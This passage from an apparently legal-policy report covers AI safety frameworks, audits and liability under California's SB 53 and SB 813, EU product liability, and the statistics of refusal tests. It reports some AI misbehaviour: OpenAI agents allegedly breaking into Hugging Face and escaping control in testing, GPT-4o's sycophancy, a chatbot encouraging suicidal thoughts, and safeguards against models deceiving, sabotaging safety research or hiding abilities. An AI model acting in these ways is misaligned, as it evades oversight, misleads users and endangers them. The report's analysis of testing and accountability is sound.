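The audits are the biggest difference. In California, the attorney general has to learn of a violation from published documents, an employee or an accident. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare the published 0.5% with the transcripts every year and ask whether there were other runs. But an auditor who checks compliance with a framework can be only as strict as the framework, and has little to check if the developer promised to test refusals "as appropriate".

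### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow the framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

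OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

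The legal answer depends on what the framework meant on the day of release. If High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework, and good faith would be no defence. If autonomy was also necessary, the dispute is about whether the proxy tests were good enough. Another question is whether a company can clarify its framework in a system card. If the clarification was a material change, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework and justify it.

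The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since, but this doesn't show that the state accepted OpenAI's reading.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California's first big lawsuit over an AI developer's testing, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, uses older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and then subpoenaed the company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

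IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither is a separate claim for SB 53's penalties. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason to use the older laws. The state could still raise a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

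The lawsuit nevertheless follows the same pattern as SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to comply with its own internal policies. A company can therefore be sued over its published safety claims even if they aren't in its framework.

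The state's account also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify such claims. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

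Private groups are trying the same approach. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can use that law only if the practice cost them money or property, which the nonprofits may struggle to show. If they succeed, developers could face private suits over their safety practices even though only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

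### Whether developers will write vaguer frameworks

The main objection to laws like SB 53 is that they penalise developers for making precise commitments, since a developer can break a promise of a 1% limit much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing. The Codex dispute supports this objection, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on unclear wording.

However, frameworks were already vague before anyone could be fined for breaking them. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

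The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The researchers, all then at the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, using a scheme that one of them had helped to write. Scoring also involved judgement, and it measured whether a company had made a commitment on paper, not whether it kept it. The companies' own best results are a better benchmark. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median, so more specific promises are possible.

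The finding most relevant to enforcement is that much of the frameworks' wording is vague. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. SB 53's 30-day rule should at least make it easier to see when a company weakens a commitment.

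Anthropic rewrote its framework less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It had pledged in the earlier version to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In the version of 24 February 2026, it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new version also relied on published roadmaps and risk reports.

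The new pause condition is weaker and harder for an outsider to check. An attorney general would have to establish how far ahead Anthropic was before showing that it should have paused. Stelling and colleagues had already warned about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because every company can then lower its standards along with the others.

The timing doesn't show that SB 53 caused the change, since competition is an obvious alternative explanation and the fines are small. If leaving a precise promise in the framework carried a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty at each release, the expected cost would be $100,000 per release, far less than a large developer could lose by delaying a model. Fines of that size give a company little reason either to rewrite its framework or to honor an expensive promise. Private lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more, so lawyers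 may still advise vaguer wording.

A better test would be to score the same 12 companies again on the same 65 criteria and see whether those subject to SB 53 became vaguer than those below the revenue threshold. With so few companies the result would be rough, but more informative than one company's revision.

### How detailed a framework should be

Ziosi writes that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The Carnegie report calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, because rules that come too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by leaving companies to design their own practices and having the government verify them. The government needs frameworks detailed enough to show whether a company kept its word, but a framework that fixes every detail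 of a test may lock the company into a test that stops working.

The table shows four ways to write the same promise about the refusal test.

| Promise | What the state would have to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "We test refusals as appropriate" | That no reasonable reading of "appropriate" fits what the company did | Almost nothing breaks it |
| "We will not release a model that readily gives dangerous answers" | That the model did so "readily" | Experts will disagree |
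| "We will not release a model that fails on more than 1% of these 1,000 published prompts" | The score | The company can train on the prompts |
| "We will not release a model that fails on more than 1% of a hidden set, as scored by a named independent tester" | The tester's result | The tester needs access, money and independence |

The fourth promise is better than the third, although the third is the most precise about the test content. The fourth fixes the property, the limit, the consequence and who decides, and it lets the tester replace the prompts without amending the framework. The developer can still change the limit, but it must publish and defend the change.

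Frameworks also need a rule for uncertain results, because many dangerous capabilities have no agreed test. A developer could promise to treat a model as having a capability unless a named test rules it out. OpenAI could have avoided much of the Codex dispute by stating in its framework whether the safeguards depended on autonomy as well as cyber capability, which proxy tests would measure autonomy, and what would happen if those tests were inconclusive.

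## Laws that give audits and standards weight in court

A developer can name an independent tester in its framework, but a court doesn't have to accept the tester's findings unless a statute requires it to. Legislators can let a passed audit count as evidence, create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, or bring the developer within a safe harbour that protects it from liability.

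Suppose the bystander injured by the home-made bomb sues a developer whose model passed an outside audit in which 0.5% of its answers were harmful. The bystander's lawyers have found an engineer's email warning that the model answered 3% of reworded requests. The table lists the three effects from weakest to strongest.

| Effect of the pass | What the developer must prove | What the bystander must prove | What the email does |
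|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | Nothing, though the audit may persuade the jury | That the developer was probably careless | The jury weighs it against the audit |
| Presumption of reasonable care | That it held the required certificate | The same, with evidence that answers the presumption | Probably cancels a weak presumption |
| Safe harbour | That it met every condition | That an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct | Matters only if it helps prove an exception |

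The first two rows differ less than they seem to, because a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway. California's Evidence Code recognises two kinds of rebuttable presumption. The first disappears once the opposing party offers evidence that would support the opposite finding. The second requires that party to disprove the presumed fact, which the plaintiff already has to do. A presumption of care therefore helps a developer mainly when the plaintiff has little evidence beyond the injury. It would matter more if the statute also required unusually strong proof of carelessness, or if courts adopted Ramakrishnan's idea of inferring negligence from a malfunction.

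### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 started out as a safe harbour. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have given the defendant an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove but which defeats the claim even if the plaintiff proves negligence. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, the policy group that doubts whether juries can judge AI testing. Fathom told the committee that it was one of the few organisations qualified to be a certifier.

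The developer would have needed to prove only that its model was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The engineer's email would have done little to help the bystander, because ignoring a warning may be careless or even reckless, but it doesn't show that the developer meant to hurt anyone.

The defence would also have covered companies that used a certified model. The committee imagined a company that put certified self-driving software on public roads despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer.

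A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. That is a good reason to let experts write standards, but it doesn't explain why an injured person should lose a claim when the experts get a standard wrong. The Consumer Attorneys of California made this point in opposing the bill. They said that if a certifier's standards were good, a court could already treat them as the standard of care, and a company could already argue that it had met them.

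The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. A plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption", and the engineer's email would probably have been enough. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version of 1 May in the same terms, so it took only about five weeks for a bill that would have ended many lawsuits to be weakened until it would have changed few.

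By January 2026 the bill instead centred on a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The June version would have had the commission write two sets of standards, one for testing whether a model met California law and the other for testing whether it went well beyond the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists that version's provisions, which no longer include a presumption of care.

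The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks for regulators or conditions for complying with other laws. It also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September omits the commission and both sets of standards.

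| Version | Who sets the standard | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers, approved by the attorney general | A full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers, under baseline rules from the attorney general | A presumption that the developer took care |
| June 2026 | A state commission | No liability solely for failing a standard |
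| Signed, September 2026 | Auditors propose their own methods, and a state agency decides which auditors qualify | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case; no liability solely for failing a standard |

### What the signed law does at a trial

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim if the auditor followed a standard "identified under this chapter". The statute doesn't require the model to have passed, so plaintiffs as well as developers can use the audit.

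Suppose an auditor's standard allows 1% harmful answers, the model scores 1.2%, and the developer releases it anyway. An injured bystander can tell the jury about the audit. But SB 813 doesn't create liability solely for failing a standard, so the bystander still has to show that a careful developer would have held the model back, and that doing so would have prevented the injury. If 1% were a mandatory legal limit, exceeding it could be enough to prove breach in many states.

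Because of the word "solely," the statute doesn't prevent a jury from combining a failed audit with the engineer's email, and together they would be much stronger evidence for the plaintiff than either one alone.

Even if the audit is relevant, a judge may still exclude it under the ordinary rules of evidence if it would mislead the jury more than it would help. The auditor's written conclusions may also be hearsay unless the auditor testifies or an exception applies. US courts already let juries hear about voluntary standards, so SB 813 probably changes little when an audit is good. It mainly stops a lawyer from arguing that the audit is irrelevant.

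It is harder to say which standards count. The statute requires California's Government Operations Agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when deciding what qualifies an auditor, and to convene working groups that help identify standards. It doesn't clearly require the agency to publish a list of approved safety tests. A developer might argue that any benchmark in an approved auditor's application is a standard identified under the law. A plaintiff could reply that the agency approved the auditor, not the benchmark.

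The evidence provision also doesn't specify who must have performed the audit. The law creates designated auditors, called independent verification organisations, but a developer could argue that an undesignated firm's audit counts too if the firm followed a recognised standard. A court would have to settle both points.

### Auditors that bring their own benchmarks

To apply for designation, an auditor must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the auditor can assess risks, employs qualified people and is independent of the companies it audits. The agency can also develop procedures to suspend auditors for reasons including misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

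Two designated auditors could therefore run very different tests. One might send each of the 1,000 published refusal prompts once, while the other might use hidden prompts and spend a month on jailbreaks. The developers of both audited models could tell a court that a designated auditor had examined their models. A plaintiff's expert would have to explain to the jury why the first audit showed less, and would need access to the method to do so.

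The law gives the public some of that information. Each designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and discloses changes in its funding. The first report can't come until 12 months after designation, so an auditor designated in June 2027 wouldn't report before June 2028.

Auditors may redact their own filings under much the same rules that SB 53 applies to developers' documents. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the audit of a particular model. A plaintiff would have to ask the court to order the developer or auditor to hand it over, and the judge could limit who sees the sensitive parts.

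The company under audit can pay the auditor at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. BSA, which represents software companies, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that auditors were competent and credible.

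SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and says that the law takes effect on 1 January. If a developer skips the audit, a plaintiff can still argue that a careful company would have had one.

### The faster timetable and the November proposals

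SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors. Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom moved that deadline to 1 May 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for another set of duties, which Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* links to the public registry of AI auditors created by a companion law, AB 1405.

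The order speeds up the agency's work but doesn't change what an audit proves in court. It also creates no rights enforceable against the state, so a developer that wants an early audit can't sue if the agency misses the May deadline. If a case goes to trial in early 2027, there may be no designated auditors yet, even though SB 813 will be in force.

The order also asked the agency whether California should go further, for example by requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 makes large developers file. An auditor would then have decided which standards were adequate.

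The agency recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that independent testing be mandatory during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released on 18 November. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that officials might also assign auditors to companies, so that developers couldn't choose auditors they expected to be lenient.

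None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and if they make a standard mandatory, they would need to decide how it affects injury cases. If California required every large developer to stay below 1% on a refusal test, a plaintiff could argue that exceeding the limit proved breach. SB 813's rule against liability "solely" for failing a standard covers only standards under its own chapter, so a new law would need a similar rule to prevent that argument.

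The recommendations also deal only with catastrophic risk so, like SB 53, they might do little for the bystander injured by the home-made bomb.

### Safe harbours in other American laws and bills

Legislators elsewhere have proposed or enacted protections that depend on following a framework or publishing documents. These protections differ in whom they cover and what they protect against.

| Law or bill | What the company must do | What it is protected from | Status |
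|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Find the violation through testing, or through internal review while substantially following a NIST AI profile or similar framework | Liability in a case by the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed | Find and fix the violation, and follow NIST's AI framework or an equivalent | Liability in a case by the attorney general | Legislators postponed it in 2025; check the current text |
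| Ohio Data Protection Act | Maintain a security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity | Negligence and similar claims over data breaches | In force since 2018 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model card and design specifications, and document the model's limits for professional users | Claims over errors when professionals use the model for clients | Introduced in June 2025; doesn't appear to have passed |
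| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Liability for very large harms | Introduced in 2026; doesn't appear to have passed |

The defences in the Texas and Colorado laws apply only when the state sues under those acts, so they would not have helped the developer against the bystander. Ohio's law is the closest working example of a safe harbour against private claims, although it concerns stolen data rather than AI. The company has to prove that it followed the framework, and a court can ask whether the security programme suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

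All three state laws refer to risk-management frameworks such as NIST's. These frameworks set no pass mark, so two experts could disagree about whether a developer had "substantially" complied. The lack of a pass mark makes the safe harbour less certain than it sounds, but it also avoids rewarding developers for training on one published test.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced, is narrower and covers professionals' use of AI. If a doctor relied on an AI model's mistaken advice about a dose, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer, provided the developer had published the required documents and kept them up to date. The bill would let a developer withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it wouldn't protect reckless or deliberate misconduct. The reasoning is that a professional who knows a model's limits is in the best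 position to catch its errors. That reasoning works better for a doctor checking one dose than for a fault that no user could reasonably detect.

The Illinois bill covers harms such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published its reports could therefore be protected after a catastrophe but still face an ordinary negligence suit over one injured bystander. A company may well want protection most against claims large enough to bankrupt it, but it is strange that people injured in a catastrophe would lose a claim that somebody injured alone would keep, even if the developer had been equally careless in both cases.

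Under the Illinois bill, a developer could also qualify for protection by publishing reports that showed weak tests, as long as it hadn't been reckless. The first version of SB 813 at least required an outside body to certify the model. Whether such protections would lead developers to test less is a separate question.

The Illinois legislature did pass another bill, SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version sent to the governor requires the auditor's report to state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures, describe the method and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Such a report could be far more useful to a jury than the fact that an audit took place, and it could help either side.

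### Federal drafts

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make some of the same ideas mandatory. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license auditors, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The auditors would check whether the developer complies with the act and whether its safety framework is adequate. They would be entitled to unredacted records and access to staff.

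The centre could then refer problems found in an audit to the US attorney general for enforcement. The committee describes no provision that would protect a developer with a clean audit from an injured person's lawsuit, or make a bad audit proof of negligence. The usual state rules would therefore determine how a jury could use the report.

Other federal proposals focus on the duty itself. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal claims against developers. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Neither appears to have become law. A federal duty would settle some disputes about whether a developer owed the plaintiff a duty of care, but a jury would still have to decide whether running a refusal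 test once, with each prompt as written, was careful enough.

### Codes and harmonised standards in Europe

In the European Union, a developer's compliance with a code or technical standard affects what a regulator must prove, while a separate directive governs what an injured person must prove. American proposals tend to mix these two questions.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and those that provide the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to meet these duties. A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account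 commitments that the company made in the code.

If a developer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities have to presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption starts once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

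Suppose a standard listed in the Official Journal set out how to test whether a model refuses requests for help with weapons, and a developer followed it. The regulator would have to show that the developer had still broken the law, perhaps because it misapplied the standard. The presumption wouldn't cover the model's cybersecurity if the standard didn't deal with it. A draft standard doesn't create the presumption, so a developer should check the Official Journal before relying on a standard.

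This presumption covers regulatory duties. In an injury lawsuit, it doesn't prove that the model was safe, but the developer can offer its compliance as evidence.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives presumptions to the injured person instead. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so a model released in October 2026 would normally fall under the old rules, though lawyers may argue about versions the developer substantially modifies later.

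The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims based on carelessness still depend on each country's law.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. In the running example, the bystander might ask for unpublished test runs, the transcripts and internal warnings such as the engineer's email. A developer may therefore have to produce tests in court that it never published.

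The directive then helps claimants who can't prove every step. The table gives invented examples.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective | The developer withholds the transcripts of a failed test |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | The law sets a 1% limit and the model scored 1.2% |
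| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective | The model suggests mixing dangerous chemicals to a user who asked how to clean a bath |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | The user follows the suggestion and inhales toxic gas |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Experts can't reconstruct why the model gave the advice |

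The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a sound test might help it do so. In the last row, for example, the developer could show that thousands of similar requests to the same model version had produced safe answers. A pass on the original refusal test would help less, because that test contains only harmful requests and the user's request was harmless.

The code of practice is voluntary, so failing to follow it wouldn't by itself trigger the second presumption, which requires a breach of a mandatory safety rule. A claimant could try to show that the same failure also breached a duty in the AI Act. The developer might answer that the duty wasn't a product safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. Following a voluntary standard isn't a complete defence.

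In most member states, a company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The company will struggle to use this defence if a published test would have exposed the defect, whether or not it ran the test.

The bomb case is harder because, under the directive's recitals, information isn't a product. The developer could argue that the bystander is really complaining about information, as if the bomber had found the instructions in a book. The bystander could reply that the defect is in the software, which should have refused the request. Courts will have to decide. If the bystander wins that point and proves that the software was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury, the developer can't reduce its liability to the bystander merely because the bomber's act also contributed.

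## Judging whether a passed test shows reasonable care

A passed test helps show that a developer took care only if the test was a reasonable way to look for the danger that later hurt somebody. A judge, regulator or expert witness can check this by asking six questions in order. A bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the test measured the wrong thing, using more prompts would not have made it adequate.

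### Did the test address the harm that occurred?

If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts over several months, its refusal of 1,000 requests for weapons instructions is irrelevant. A test on the right subject can also miss the harm if it leaves out the conditions in which the harm arises. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. That makes it harder to defend testing with single prompts, which the parents in *Raine* complain about.

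Sometimes the developer has thought of the harm but hasn't tested for it. After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to agree with or flatter users), OpenAI said that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it. In a lawsuit, those discussions would help the plaintiff prove that the harm was foreseeable.

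Test documentation often doesn't help with this question. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks. Only 34% specified which risks they left out, so an expert witness will often have to work out the omissions from the prompts.

### Was the tested version the one the developer released?

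The expert should compare the test record with the product as it was on the day of the injury, including the model version, its standing instructions and any filters around it. A pass is weaker evidence if the developer updated the model between the test and the injury.

The test should also use the same safeguards as the deployed system, except in a dangerous-capability test, which usually runs without them. In that case, the developer needs separate evidence that the safeguards work.

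### How hard did the testers try?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) measures effort against what a motivated bad actor would do, but says that nobody has settled how much effort is appropriate. Mukherjee and Chang argue that failing to test rigorously for jailbreaks would be strong evidence of breach. This seems right for a chatbot that anyone can use, but less so for a model that only a hospital's staff can use.

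A list of methods doesn't show that the testers did enough. Stelling and colleagues gave one company half marks because its framework listed prompt engineering, further training and tool use but didn't show that these matched what attackers would try. An expert witness can ask the developer for evidence of that match and for the reason the testers stopped when they did.

Later suits repeat the allegation in *Raine* that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 allege that the company's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court has coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, which include claims of inadequate safety testing. No court has found these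 claims true.

The length of a testing period is a poor measure of effort, since 40 testers can do more in a week than four can in a month. If a developer cut its planned testing short, that is better evidence of whether it took reasonable care, because it had already judged how much testing the model needed.

### Were there enough trials?

The model in the running example gave five harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, which is well inside the 1% limit. But a model with a true rate above 1% can also give five or fewer by luck. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate, p, at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

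Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), for k from 0 to 5, = 0.05

p ≈ 1.05%

The model therefore passed the 1% mark, but the result does not show, at 95% confidence, that its true rate of harmful answers is below 1%. Four harmful answers would have been few enough to show that. With no harmful answers, the equation is (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives an upper limit of about 0.3%. For any test with no harmful answers, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts.

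| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers the bound allows in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | 91,000 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 105,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% | 169,000 |

A court needn't insist on 95%, because a civil claim depends on what is more likely than not. If every true rate was equally likely before the test, then after five harmful answers there is about a 93% chance that the rate is below 1%. Whether a careful developer would accept the remaining 7% chance that it is higher depends on how serious the harm would be and what more testing would cost, as in the Hand formula.

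All these figures assume that the test prompts are a fair sample of real users' harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that without some link between the test prompts and real requests, a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks.

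How often people make each kind of request also matters. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each kind that the model fails to refuse by how common that kind is. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones. After this adjustment, unrefused self-harm requests make up about one in 90,000 of all requests and unrefused hateful ones about one in 15,000, which widens the gap from about twofold to sixfold. Their figures for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula, apparently because the table swaps the frequencies of the two categories.

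As in the comparison of public and hidden prompts, several wordings of one request count for less than separate requests. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are really 100 requests, each worded ten ways, and that the model's answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.1:

Effective number of prompts = 1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 526

A clean result would then be consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.6%, about twice the earlier figure. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping.

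An expert should also check what the developer counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt (1.2%, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per answer, which is what users experience.

A test that samples one answer per prompt can miss many prompts that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) sent 313 harmful prompts to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully on a single try, but 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

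Over 10,000 tries per prompt, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of prompts at least once. But the same grader flagged far fewer of Olmo's prompts than of Llama's, so its mistakes probably don't explain all of Llama's result. Hardly anyone would type a request 10,000 times, though an attacker could write a program to do it.

Ruling out lower rates of harmful answers requires much larger tests. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts a model must answer, with no harmful answers, to rule out a given rate at 95% confidence.

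| Rate to rule out | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A refusal test of ordinary size can therefore provide useful evidence about common harms, but not about a catastrophe that would be intolerable at one request in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it didn't do so in the test. They then use the highest estimates to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for a set of 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are too imprecise to enforce a 1% limit, but a developer could use them to recognise that a clean result on a small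 test is misleading.

### Are there signs of gaming?

If the prompts were public, the expert should look for results on hidden or reworded prompts and ask how many versions or runs came before the reported pass. Without that information, the 1.05% bound may apply only to prompts already used to train or tune the model.

A developer can train on published test prompts by accident, so contamination alone doesn't show carelessness. A developer that suspected contamination and ran 1,000 fresh prompts before release took care, even though its score on the public test is worthless as evidence.

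### What did the developer do with the result?

The developer still has decisions to make after a model passes. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes judging frameworks partly on whether they include safety margins and more than one way of assessing risk. In the running example, the developer could add a margin by requiring the upper bound, not just the measured rate, to be below 1%. The model with five harmful answers would narrowly fail. If the developer then ran 1,000 more prompts and got five more harmful answers, the bound for all 2,000 would be about 0.85%, and the model would pass.

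The developer should also read the five harmful answers. If all five explain how to make the same nerve agent, the model has a specific fault that can't be seen from the 0.5% average.

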